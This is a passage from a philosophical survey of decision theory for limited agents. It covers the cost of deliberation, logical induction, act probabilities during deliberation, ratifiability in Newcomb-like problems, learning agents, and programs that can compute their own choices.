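An agent that follows the best policy may still think for a very long time. Hay and colleagues show that its expected number of calculations is at most the value of knowing everything relevant, divided by the cost of a calculation. For options A and B above, this limit is 2.5. But there may be no limit in a particular case. Suppose an agent can simulate an option that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and its alternative succeeds half the time. If simulations cost little enough, the agent should continue while successes and failures are nearly balanced, and they can stay balanced for any number of steps. The agent can therefore spend more on deciding than the decision was worth, because it can't recover what it has already spent and one more simulation is still worth the cost. With probability one it will eventually stop, like the agent that bought observations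 one at a time.

### Deciding how long to think

In practice, working out the value of thinking also takes thought, which these examples ignored. Suppose the agent loses 2 by working out whether the calculation about B is worth doing. It will correctly conclude that it is, and end up with an expected 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would get by taking A without any thought. It could avoid this loss if it knew in advance that the question wasn't worth considering, but finding that out might take thought as well. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes how this problem recurs at each level, since optimising the reasoning about reasoning requires a further reasoner.

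Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats this regress as a problem for economic theory. Economists had explained imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that deciding takes. But if someone chooses actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that she chooses her decision procedure perfectly.

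In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take 100 dollars or a payment that is 0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars otherwise. The agent knows the rule but not what it implies, so a realistic list of options must include trying to work out whether the number is prime. The agent may then be unsure whether its calculator can do the calculation, so the list should also include ways to find out, such as buying a book of algorithms. These options bring new uncertainties, which require still more options.

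Lipman asks whether some set of options is complete in this respect. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about the options in a set O, and let D(U(O)) be the set of options it has once every way of resolving that uncertainty is included. A complete set satisfies

O = D(U(O))

so it is a fixed point. One might hope to reach it by starting with the basic actions and expanding the list again and again. In general, no finite number of expansions is enough, and even the whole infinite sequence may not settle. Lipman proves that the process always reaches a fixed point if it continues "transfinitely", which roughly means treating the result of all the finite stages as a new starting point and expanding again. The philosopher Saul Kripke had used a similar construction in 1975 to deal with a regress in defining truth.

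The theorist goes through this sequence to describe everything the agent could do, including every way of thinking about how to think, but the agent doesn't have to. The agent takes whichever option it perceives as best. Lipman argues that a theory has to assume this, because nothing could explain why someone would see one option as best and choose another. Professor Procrastinate, who fails to write a review he wants written, is a possible counterexample.

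This shows that a theorist can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the procedure it considers best. It doesn't show how an agent should decide how long to think. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they can be entirely wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes its calculator is broken would not use it, yet would still count as choosing optimally. He also leaves aside how difficult the calculations are. Lipman (1999) later looked, in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, for axioms that could describe such agents.

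### How hard it is to choose what to think about

Conitzer and Sandholm show that three basic versions of the problem are all at least "NP-hard". A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found such a method. Here "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

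In the first version, the agent divides its thinking time among several problems. For example, a newspaper has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. The best use of the first hour therefore depends on whether there will be a sixth hour. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-hard even if the agent can predict exactly how much each hour will achieve. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city achieves less than the last, but they note that many algorithms have a setup phase that achieves nothing.

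In the second version, the agent chooses which of several options to evaluate before picking one. This problem is NP-hard even if any option can be evaluated in a single step with two possible results.

The robot at the gap faces the third version, in which the agent chooses tests to find out what situation it is in. This version is NP-hard even if the situation determines every test result. If the results also depend on chance, as they do for the robot, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

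These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular agent may never face one. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the policy that decision theory recommends isn't always feasible, but they don't intend the results as an argument against reasoning about reasoning. They suggest looking for good approximations and for special cases that are easier to solve.

### What menus reveal about the cost of thinking

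*A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) shows how to infer from someone's ranking of menus how hard she finds it to make up her mind, which an observer can't see. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether a diner goes to a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait until she knows where she is going. If thinking about her tastes takes effort, she may prefer to wait so that she doesn't have to think about a meal she won't eat.

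Suppose that in each restaurant one dish would be worth 10 to her and the other 4, and that thinking about a menu long enough to find out which is which reduces her payoff by 2. A dish picked without thinking is worth 7 on average. If she chooses after the toss, she will think about one menu and get 10 − 2 = 8. If she chooses before the toss, thinking about both menus would give her 10 − 4 = 6, thinking about one would give her (10 + 7)/2 − 2 = 6.5, and picking both dishes without thinking would give her 7. She therefore gets 1 more by waiting until after the toss to choose.

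Choosing before the toss amounts to choosing from a mixture of the two menus. Each menu is worth 8, so independence requires the mixture to be worth 8 too, but it is worth only 7. Ergin and Sarver replace independence with two weaker axioms. The first says that a mixture of two menus is never better than the better of the two. The second says that if the diner's choice from a menu will count only with some probability, and she will otherwise get a fixed meal, then changing the fixed meal doesn't change her ranking of the menus. If her choice between tuna and salmon has only an even chance of counting, thinking gains her 3/2 and loses her 2, so she won't think, whatever the fixed meal is.

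If her ranking also satisfies completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse, then the worth of a menu A is

V(A) = max_g [E(max_x u(x | g)) − c(g)]

Here g is a way of thinking, c(g) is its cost, x is an item in A, and u(x | g) is the worth of x given what the thinking reveals. E is the average over what the thinking might reveal. The formula has the same form as Russell and Wefald's calculation, but the observer infers the costs from the diner's preferences.

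The mixed menus make the inference possible. Tuna alone or salmon alone is worth 7 to the diner, and having both is worth 8. A second diner, who finds out her tastes without effort, would give the same values if one dish were worth 8 to her and the other 6. But the second diner would lose nothing by choosing before the toss, while the first would lose 1. Ergin and Sarver prove that a full ranking of menus of gambles uniquely determines the possible results of thinking and their costs. As in earlier work on menus, though, the ranking doesn't separate the probability of a taste from its strength.

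They offer their theorem as an "as if" solution to the regress. Someone whose ranking satisfies the axioms behaves as if she had already found the best way to think about each menu, whether or not she has. But the ranking shows only how much effort she expects thinking to take and what she expects it to achieve, because the model doesn't include her later choice from the menu. The axioms also exclude diners who prefer a shorter menu because they fear regret or temptation.

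### Refining an option

Thinking can also reveal that an option contains several others. In an example from *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They can divide it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, so "divide the orange" now covers two different options for her, taking the part with the seeds or taking the rind.

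Before she reflects, she doesn't know what distinctions she will find or how she will value them. Under the paper's version of the reflection principle, her present value for an option A must equal the average value she expects its versions to have:

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give the two versions after reflection, and q is the probability she will then give to the first version, supposing that she chooses A. E averages over all the ways her reflection might turn out.

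Suppose she values dividing the orange at 5 and fighting at less than 5. She expects to find that one version of dividing it is worth 8 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to be the one she would get if she simply agreed to divide. This satisfies the condition because (8 + 2)/2 = 5. After reflecting, she can choose the version worth 8, so she expects to gain 3.

The general proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is above it if the numbers differ and both weights are positive. So if reflection is free, refining the option the agent now ranks highest has positive expected value if there is some chance that its versions will differ in value. This result is stronger than Good's theorem, which guarantees only that free evidence does no harm, because refinement gives the agent new options to choose between.

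The guarantee holds only if she can choose either version. The baker wants the rind for pastries, so nobody will stop her from taking the seeds. If the baker also wanted the seeds, she couldn't count on getting the 8 just by noticing the difference.

It also relies on her later values being worth following. Suppose a persuasive dealer would convince her that the rind is worth 8 and the seeds 2, whereas calm reflection would lead her to value them the other way round. The average is still 5, so the condition holds. Under the theorem she gains 3, because it uses the values she will have after the conversation, but by her calmer judgement she would end up with something worth 2. The paper excludes such cases by considering only changes that make her existing commitments more precise. She therefore has to judge beforehand whether a conversation will clarify her values or replace them, much as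 Ulysses had to judge what the Sirens' song would do to his beliefs.

If each refinement reduces her payoff by a fixed amount, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as that reduction. With gains of 3, 1 and 0.4 and a reduction of 0.8 per refinement, she should refine twice, for a net gain of 2.4. This rule can fail if the gains don't shrink steadily. In the example with two digits of π, the first calculation gained nothing by itself and the second gained 2.5, so an agent following the rule would never start.

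Refinement can also help when an agent can't decide how to weigh two values against each other. Someone who cares about both honesty and compassion may be torn between telling a friend a painful truth and keeping quiet. If she thinks of a way to tell the truth that is kinder than silence, she can choose it without weighing honesty against compassion. The paper proves that reflection has some chance of revealing such an option unless the agent's expectations rule it out, but reflection may also leave the dilemma unchanged.

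### Probabilities for unproved statements

To value a calculation, an agent needs probabilities for the calculation's possible results. In the example with options A and B, the agent gave each result a probability of 1/2, but the laws of probability would require it to be certain of the correct result already. *Logical Induction* offers a standard for such probabilities that doesn't assume logical omniscience.

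Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems as the trading goes on. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. They construct an algorithm that is a logical inductor. Each day, it looks for an approximate fixed point, which is a set of prices at which the traders can gain almost nothing, even though their trades depend on the prices.

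If nobody can efficiently predict remote digits of π, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent for large n, because traders could exploit a persistently different probability. It can also learn patterns long before it has proofs of them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

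The inductor also assigns probabilities to claims about its own later probabilities. In the long run, its present probability for a statement approximately equals the expected value of its probability for that statement on a given later day. As Khan's prisoner showed, this isn't enough for trust, so Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger result. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 0.95, the inductor's present probability for that statement is at least 0.95.

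This can't hold exactly for every statement. One exception is "tomorrow, my probability for this statement will be below 0.5". Assuming that tomorrow's probability will be 0.5 or more makes the statement false, so its probability under that assumption should be 0. The theorem avoids the problem by using only an approximate assumption about the inductor's later probability. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the inductor's probability for each statement on the day it refers to approaches 0.5. If that probability were predictably lower, the statement would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were predictably higher, they would sell.

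A logical inductor can therefore learn to trust its later calculations without assuming that it knows their results. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how long this takes are poor. An agent facing a single choice today can't be sure its probabilities are reliable yet. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to calculate. It could give an agent a probability that option B is worth 10, but the agent would need another method to decide whether to give up 1 to find out.

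## Predicting the choice one is now making

An agent can forecast a later choice first and then rank its present options. But a forecast of the choice it is making now depends on how it ranks those options. If the ranking also depends on the forecast, the agent has to find a forecast and a ranking that are consistent with each other, and there may be one such pair, several or none.

### Advice that comes with a prediction

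Gaifman's Adam, who could take 10 or 20 dollars and would get 100 more for acting irrationally, escaped this circle by leaving the bonus out of his reasoning. But the circle seems to return, because without the bonus 20 dollars is clearly better, so taking 10 would be irrational and would apparently earn the bonus. Gaifman replies that Adam can't make use of this, because taking 10 dollars *in order to* get the bonus wouldn't be irrational. If Adam takes 10 on a whim, while believing that 20 would be better, he will get the bonus, probably to his surprise. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because if tossing is rational, it earns no bonus and is worth only 15 dollars on average.

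In Gaifman's more realistic case, Clive asks Eve to lend him 1,000 dollars and promises to return it with 500 dollars in interest. Not lending is worth 0 to Eve. Lending is worth 13 if Clive keeps his promise, 7 if he returns only the loan, and −16 if he returns nothing. Eve gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so lending is worth 8.9. She then meets Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, who gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which makes lending worth −3.3. Cassandra advises against the loan but predicts that Eve will make it anyway.

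Eve averages the two opinions, and the weight she gives Cassandra's depends on how often Cassandra has been right. With a weight of 0.8, lending is worth 0.2 × 8.9 − 0.8 × 3.3 = −0.86, so Eve should decline. But declining would make Cassandra's prediction about her false. If that lowers the weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.3 × 8.9 − 0.7 × 3.3 = 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, so she should decline. Either choice will immediately seem to give her a reason to regret it.

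The same thing can happen without any averaging. Suppose Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise does what she is inclined to do, which is to lend. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, advises her not to lend. If Eve declines, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, which is too low for Eve to follow her advice. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, and Eve should have followed the advice.

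Gaifman answers that Eve can't let Cassandra's advice guide a choice and also use that choice to judge how good the advice is. A failed prediction will count against Cassandra the next time Eve consults her, but it has no bearing on this loan. Eve should keep the weight at 0.8 and decline.

### What an agent's reasons may refer to

This answer follows from what Gaifman calls the *acyclicity principle*, which he also applied to Adam. Under this principle, an agent's reasons may refer to its options but not to its present act of choosing among them. There is an exception for signalling, as when a woman meets a friend at the airport mainly so that the friend will know she chose to come.

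The principle rules out fewer self-predictions than it seems to. If a friend who calculates faster tells the agent "you'll choose A", she may choose A without finishing her own calculation, because she had already decided to follow its result. On Gaifman's account, someone who thinks she will probably accept a job offer may have left the decision to her inclinations, which she then predicts as she would predict a partner's behaviour.

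The principle still lets an agent's reasons refer to its past and future choices, but this is less straightforward if those choices are linked to the present one. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) imagines deciding between pizza and Chinese food while believing that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. If he assigns a probability of 0.6 to choosing pizza next Tuesday, he must assign the same probability to choosing it tonight.

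*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) shows that a looser link has a similar effect. Suppose a diner will have pizza next Tuesday with probability 0.9 if she has it tonight, and 0.2 if she doesn't. If her overall probability for pizza next Tuesday is 0.55, then her probability p for pizza tonight satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.55, so p is 1/2. To avoid forecasting tonight's choice, she must also give up her overall forecast for next Tuesday.

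She can keep the conditional forecasts, 0.9 and 0.2, which are the only forecasts that backward induction requires. In "take 6 or wait", the agent needs the probability that it will choose B *if it waits*. It doesn't need its overall probability of choosing B, which also depends on whether it will wait.

Even a conditional forecast can treat the present choice as evidence. An agent who thinks "If I skip training today, I'll lose momentum and skip it tomorrow" has an ordinary reason to train, because she is considering an effect of skipping. If she instead thinks "If I train today, that will show that I'm someone who trains tomorrow", she is treating today's choice only as a sign. Gaifman rejects a parallel argument about identical twins deciding separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but one twin might reason that since they think alike,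 her cooperating would mean that the other cooperates too. Gaifman objects that this reason depends on her own act of choosing and undermines itself, because once she concludes that her twin will cooperate, she does better by not cooperating.

He would accept a version of the argument in which facts other than the twins' shared reasoning showed that their actions went together. The agent would then no longer regard her choice as irrelevant to the other twin's. So the distinction between present and future choices holds for linked choices only if the agent can first judge what her present choice bears on, and she can't get that judgement from the acyclicity principle.

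### Whether a deliberating agent has act probabilities

Gaifman's principle implies that an agent shouldn't estimate how likely she is to take an option while she is deliberating about it. Levi defends the same view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* and credits Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him towards it. Levi and Spohn hold that a deliberating agent has no probabilities at all for the acts she is choosing between. Many philosophers share the more modest view that she can't be *certain* what she will choose, because certainty would mean that she had finished deliberating.

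Spohn's main argument in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* is that a decision rule does not need the probabilities an agent assigns to her current options. It needs only what each option would lead to and how much she would like that. Once she has found the best option, she can easily predict that she will take it, but this prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. The argument applies only to the choice she is now making. She can predict her later choices by predicting the beliefs and desires she will have when she makes them.

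He also argued that an agent's willingness to bet on her own choice doesn't reveal a probability for that choice, because it depends on how much she would gain. Suppose option B is worth 4 more to her than option A, and someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. The net gain of 5 makes A the better option, so she can take the bet and do A. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so she would rather refuse it and do B. But if she had a probability for A, she should accept either bet whenever that probability was above 2/3, since the price is two thirds of the payment in both cases.

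Rabinowicz replies that betting on an action is different from deciding to do it. The argument works only if the agent is certain that she will do A once she has bet on it, and therefore certain that she will act rationally. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is rational, she is also certain what she will choose, which even the modest view rules out. The argument can be revised to assume only that the offer of a bet would make A more likely, so that betting can't measure how likely A was before the offer. Rabinowicz points out that the revised argument applies equally to bets on actions next year, which Levi thinks an agent can predict.

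Levi's own argument combines the bet and the action. Let A be worth 10 and B worth 6, and suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 1 if the agent does A. Buying the ticket and doing A is worth 10, more than doing B without a ticket. She is therefore willing to pay 1 for the ticket, which suggests that her probability for A is 1 and for B is 0. But on Levi's view, something she is certain not to do isn't an option. Only the best option would then be available, so advice to choose it could never rule anything out. Levi concludes that the agent has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between.

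The weak point is the inference that an agent who is willing to buy the ticket and do A is also willing to buy the ticket alone. Rabinowicz gives the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Similarly, an agent who is unsure whether she will do A may be willing to do both but not to buy the ticket alone.

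Hájek finds the ban itself hard to believe. Suppose someone thinks in the afternoon that she is equally likely to order red or white wine at dinner. On Levi and Spohn's view, she loses this probability when she starts to deliberate, although she has learned nothing that would remove it, and she has a probability again once she decides. Conditionalisation explains neither change. While deliberating, she can also surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

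The gaps would also spread beyond the agent's own choices. If someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq were sure that his wife would worry if and only if he went to Iraq, he couldn't have a probability that she will worry.

These objections are strong against the claim that a deliberating agent *has* no act probabilities, but weaker against the claim that she shouldn't use them to choose. Rabinowicz suggests a reading on which she keeps the afternoon's forecast in the part of her mind that assesses evidence, but doesn't use it in the part that makes the choice. The philosopher James Joyce also separates the two claims. He holds that an agent's beliefs about what she will do don't help justify her action, but do help cause it, because they tend to be self-fulfilling.

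Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words, or depends on which model of belief one adopts. If a probability is by definition a disposition to bet, an agent has none for her present options, but the model can easily be extended so that she does. Their later article *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that Joyce disagrees with Levi and Spohn mainly about how to use "intention", "prediction" and "belief". These arguments don't fully settle the dispute, because in some decision problems the probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts change the recommended choice.

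### Models that include the agent's own decision

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers an agent $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks.

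*Causal decision theory* values an option by what it would cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because doing so yields 1,000 dollars more whatever the prediction was. It recommends against drinking, because the scan is over by noon and drinking would only cause illness. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what an option is evidence for, recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it.

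Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, accepts causal decision theory but rejects its usual advice in both puzzles. He had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976. His new models are *reflexive*, meaning they include the agent's decision situation as a variable with its own causes and effects. His rule of reflective choice relies on a similar move to a higher-level model.

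Let the money be worth 10 and the illness −1. If the agent decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and what she does at noon. Deciding to drink is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and deciding not to drink is worth 0, so she should decide to drink and then do so. If she leaves the decision until noon, the reading is already fixed, and not drinking is better by 1.

Spohn shows how to derive an ordinary decision model from the reflexive model by deleting the variable for the decision situation while keeping the connections that ran through it. In the toxin puzzle, this leaves an arrow from drinking to the earlier scan. The arrow means that the deleted decision caused both, not that drinking changes the past. The derived model contains no probability for the choice the agent is now making, so Spohn keeps his restriction on such probabilities. In the reflexive model the agent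 does have such a probability, but it has no effect on which option is best.

Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone with the desire gains nothing by abstaining. Now suppose instead that the desire causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Spohn argues that a rational person then wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

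Spohn's agent counts the effects of her decision among her reasons for making it. This assumes that a reason for *having* an attitude can lead someone to have it. Gaifman denies this in a case much like Kavka's toxin puzzle. Mr. Z. clamps a device to an agent's head and offers her 100 dollars for genuinely choosing A, not merely doing it. Gaifman thinks it is incoherent to ask her to produce the choice in herself for the sake of the device, because she can't try to have an intention in order to have it.

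The two also differ about what happens at noon. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. A critic of resolute choice will object that when the agent is holding the glass, she prefers not to drink and has nothing left to gain by drinking. Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem needs a further assumption, because people usually first hear about the boxes when they are standing in front of them. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before they ever think about it. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account. He also admits that he doesn't know the general decision rule for reflexive models, though the two puzzles need only the simplest case.

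### Options that look worse once chosen

Most causal decision theorists let act probabilities affect the calculation. They weight each possible state of the world by the agent's present probability for it. If a state is correlated with her choice, as a prediction of it is, its probability depends on what she expects to choose. Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role is true of his own models but not of these calculations, because his models treat whatever the choice doesn't affect as statistically independent of it.

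The standard example is *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in the 1970s. Death will come for a man tomorrow, and has already gone to whichever city it predicts he will be in. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Suppose Death always predicts correctly and the man gives probability s to staying. He should then give probability s to Death being in Damascus, so staying is worth 10(1 − s) to him and fleeing is worth 10s. If he is 80 per cent sure that he will stay, staying is worth 2 and fleeing is worth 8. If this makes him 80 per cent sure that he will flee, staying is worth 8 and fleeing is worth 2.

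An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as the others once the agent is sure of taking it. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. The only stable forecast is s = 1/2, at which both cities are worth 5, so it gives the man no reason to choose one over the other. If Death can predict only the man's probabilities, and not how a coin will land, the man can do better by tossing one, which gives him an even chance of survival. On Gaifman's account, the man has already made his choice when he decides to toss the coin, so predicting how it lands isn't predicting his choice.

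Several options can also be ratifiable. Suppose two players with the same policy get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. An agent sure of choosing either action will prefer that action, even though both players would do better if they chose *a*. Choosing *a* with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, because each action then has an expected payoff of 2/3. The forecast partly determines which option is best, as it does for someone who will keep a resolution only if she expects to.

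### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Because adding an option can change which others are ratifiable, an agent who chooses only ratifiable options can violate menu independence. Schwarz (2017), in *Three kinds of preference*, gives a problem with three options and a very reliable predictor, whose prediction the choice doesn't affect:

| Choice | If the prediction was A | If the prediction was B | If the prediction was C |
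|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

An agent who is sure she will choose C would prefer B, and if she is sure she will choose B, she would prefer A. If she is sure she will choose A, no other option is better. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent must choose A, even if she at first thought a prediction of C likely enough to make B look best.

If B is removed and the predictor never predicts it, C is ratifiable, because when she is sure of C, it is worth 9 and A is worth 0. C is also better than A as soon as she gives C any probability. She can therefore choose C when B is missing but has to choose A when B is available, although she never chooses B. Schwarz credits Ellery Eells and William Harper with showing in 1991, in effect, that preferences of this kind violate some popular axioms. Such preferences follow expected utility only after deliberation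 has changed the agent's probabilities, and the change depends on which options she has.

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, finds a case that doesn't depend on how deliberation changes those probabilities. An agent may take one of three boxes. If the prediction was A, box B contains 100 dollars and box C a bill for 100 dollars. If it was B, the money is in C and the bill in A, and if it was C, the money is in A and the bill in B. The predicted box is always empty. Each prediction is correct with probability 0.8, and each of the two possible mistakes has probability 0.1. If the agent's act probabilities are a, b and c, the values of the boxes are

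A: 70(c − b)  B: 70(a − c)  C: 70(b − a)

If she can't take C, then c is 0 and a + b is 1, so B is worth 70 more than A whatever she expects to do. Likewise, C beats B when A is missing, and A beats C when B is missing. So whichever box she chooses from all three, there is another she would choose over it if only those two were available.

The cycle can also cost her money. Suppose she can take A now, or refuse it and then choose between B and C. She knows she would then choose C, and she prefers A to C, so she takes A. If she can instead take B now, or refuse it and then choose between A and C, she knows she would choose A, and she prefers B to A, so she takes B. Now suppose she faces the first decision but can pay 60 dollars to switch to the second. She gets B if she pays and A if she doesn't. B is worth 70 dollars more to her than A, so she pays. Yet she could have had B for nothing by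 not paying, refusing A and then taking B. She loses the 60 dollars even though her tastes never change and she learns nothing unexpected.

Gallow argues that C is relevant to the choice between A and B. When C is available, the agent prefers A to C and C to B, which gives her a new reason to prefer A to B. He therefore proposes that menu independence apply only if the added options don't create a new cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. His theory satisfies this revised principle and treats the three boxes as equally good when all are available.

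He considers a simpler defence, that the menus differ because the act probabilities differ, but rejects it because menu independence would then rule out nothing. With only A and B available, their probabilities must add up to 1, so an agent who gives C any probability on the larger menu could never be in a comparable position on the smaller one.

Standard causal decision theory violates even the revised principle, as an example without a cycle shows. Suppose an agent must choose between boxes F and G, and a predictor that is 80 per cent reliable has predicted her choice. If the prediction was F, then F holds 50 dollars and G is empty. If it was G, then F is empty and G holds 60 dollars. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take either box values F at 25 dollars and G at 30, so she takes G. Now add a duplicate of F, which always holds the same amount as F, and suppose the predictor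 counts taking it as taking F. If she starts by giving each of the three boxes a probability of 1/3, she thinks a prediction of F has probability 0.6. She then values F and its duplicate at 30 dollars each and G at 24, so she takes F or its duplicate.

Gallow doesn't claim that his diagnosis prevents the loss of 60 dollars. He compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly ruin a shared resource. The agent's earlier and later selves each choose well by their own standards, but neither can commit the other to a choice. Someone who could resolve to refuse A and then take B would keep the money. The diagnosis explains why the preferences for pairs of boxes needn't agree with the choice among all three, but leaves open whether an agent should act on those preferences when she could follow a better plan. The ranking of the boxes varies with the menu and with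 what she expects to do, while the value of each amount of money stays fixed.

### Learning agents

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study artificial agents that meet such problems repeatedly and learn from the results. In one example, a self-driving car alternates at random between careful and aggressive days, and other drivers don't know which it is. Careful driving may prove better, because it prevents more harm than the delays cause. But if other drivers know that every car of this type is careful, they may cut in front of it, which makes the delays longer. The reward then depends on the agent's policy as well as its action.

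Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the reward for each action, increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate, and update their estimates from experience. They prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy, which may be a mixture of actions, is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward given that policy. If some other action did better, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy.

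A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy never cause sudden jumps in the environment's response. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time.

The agent may never reach that policy. One common type of learner takes the action that looks best, apart from random experiments that become steadily rarer. This learner is never equally likely to choose either city, so in Death in Damascus its policy can't settle. Another common type chooses more evenly when its estimates are close, and gradually becomes less random. In simulations of a version where going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there, this second learner reliably found the ratifiable policy of going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with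 three actions in which the same learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy there is to take each action a third of the time, and when the agent gets close to that policy, what it learns tends to push it away again.

Reaching a ratifiable policy isn't always desirable. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and taking both boxes always adds 5. Always taking one box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But taking both is the only ratifiable policy, because under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

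Bell and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors shows both problems. The agent gets 1 for winning, 0 for a draw and −10 for losing, against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 on average. Always playing rock would earn 0, because every game would be a draw. But an agent that mostly plays rock learns that paper would win, so it switches to paper, and later to scissors. In simulations, one type of learner kept moving between the three, with each cycle taking longer than the last. They conjecture that neither type ever settles in this game.

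An agent could avoid the cycle by estimating what each whole policy would earn, instead of holding its policy fixed and comparing single actions. It would then find that always playing rock earns more than mixing. Bell and colleagues note that researchers have begun to study this kind of learning in ordinary environments, but leave open how practical it is when the environment responds to the policy.

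## Agents that can calculate their own choice

A person can usually only estimate what she is about to choose, but a computer program may be able to work it out. A standard technique lets a program contain a complete copy of its own code, so with enough computing power it could derive its output in advance. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code would be certain of its choice without calculating it.

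### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses a₀, and pays 0 otherwise. Suppose the program is deterministic, so it gives the same output every time it runs on the problem. Suppose also that the agent is logically omniscient and always takes the option it ranks higher.

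If the program chooses a₀, the agent knows this, so it knows that a₁ yields 1. It therefore ranks a₁ above a₀ and takes a₁, which contradicts the program's choice of a₀. If the program chooses a₁, the agent knows that a₁ yields 0, so it ranks a₀ higher and takes a₀, which is again a contradiction. The program has to choose one or the other, so no such agent can exist.

The agent ranks 1 above 1/2 and 1/2 above 0 throughout, so the ranking of outcomes does not cause the problem. As in Death in Damascus, neither option is ratifiable. The man in Damascus could settle on a forecast of 1/2, but this agent cannot, because it is already certain of its output. Gaifman would forbid the agent to count its present choice among its reasons, but the payoff of a₁ depends only on that choice.

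Oesterheld and colleagues call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but point out that games between rational agents have the same features. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, the loser foresaw the loss and should have chosen differently, whatever the two choices were. The programs also cannot predict each other by running each other's code, because each run would start another and neither program would finish.

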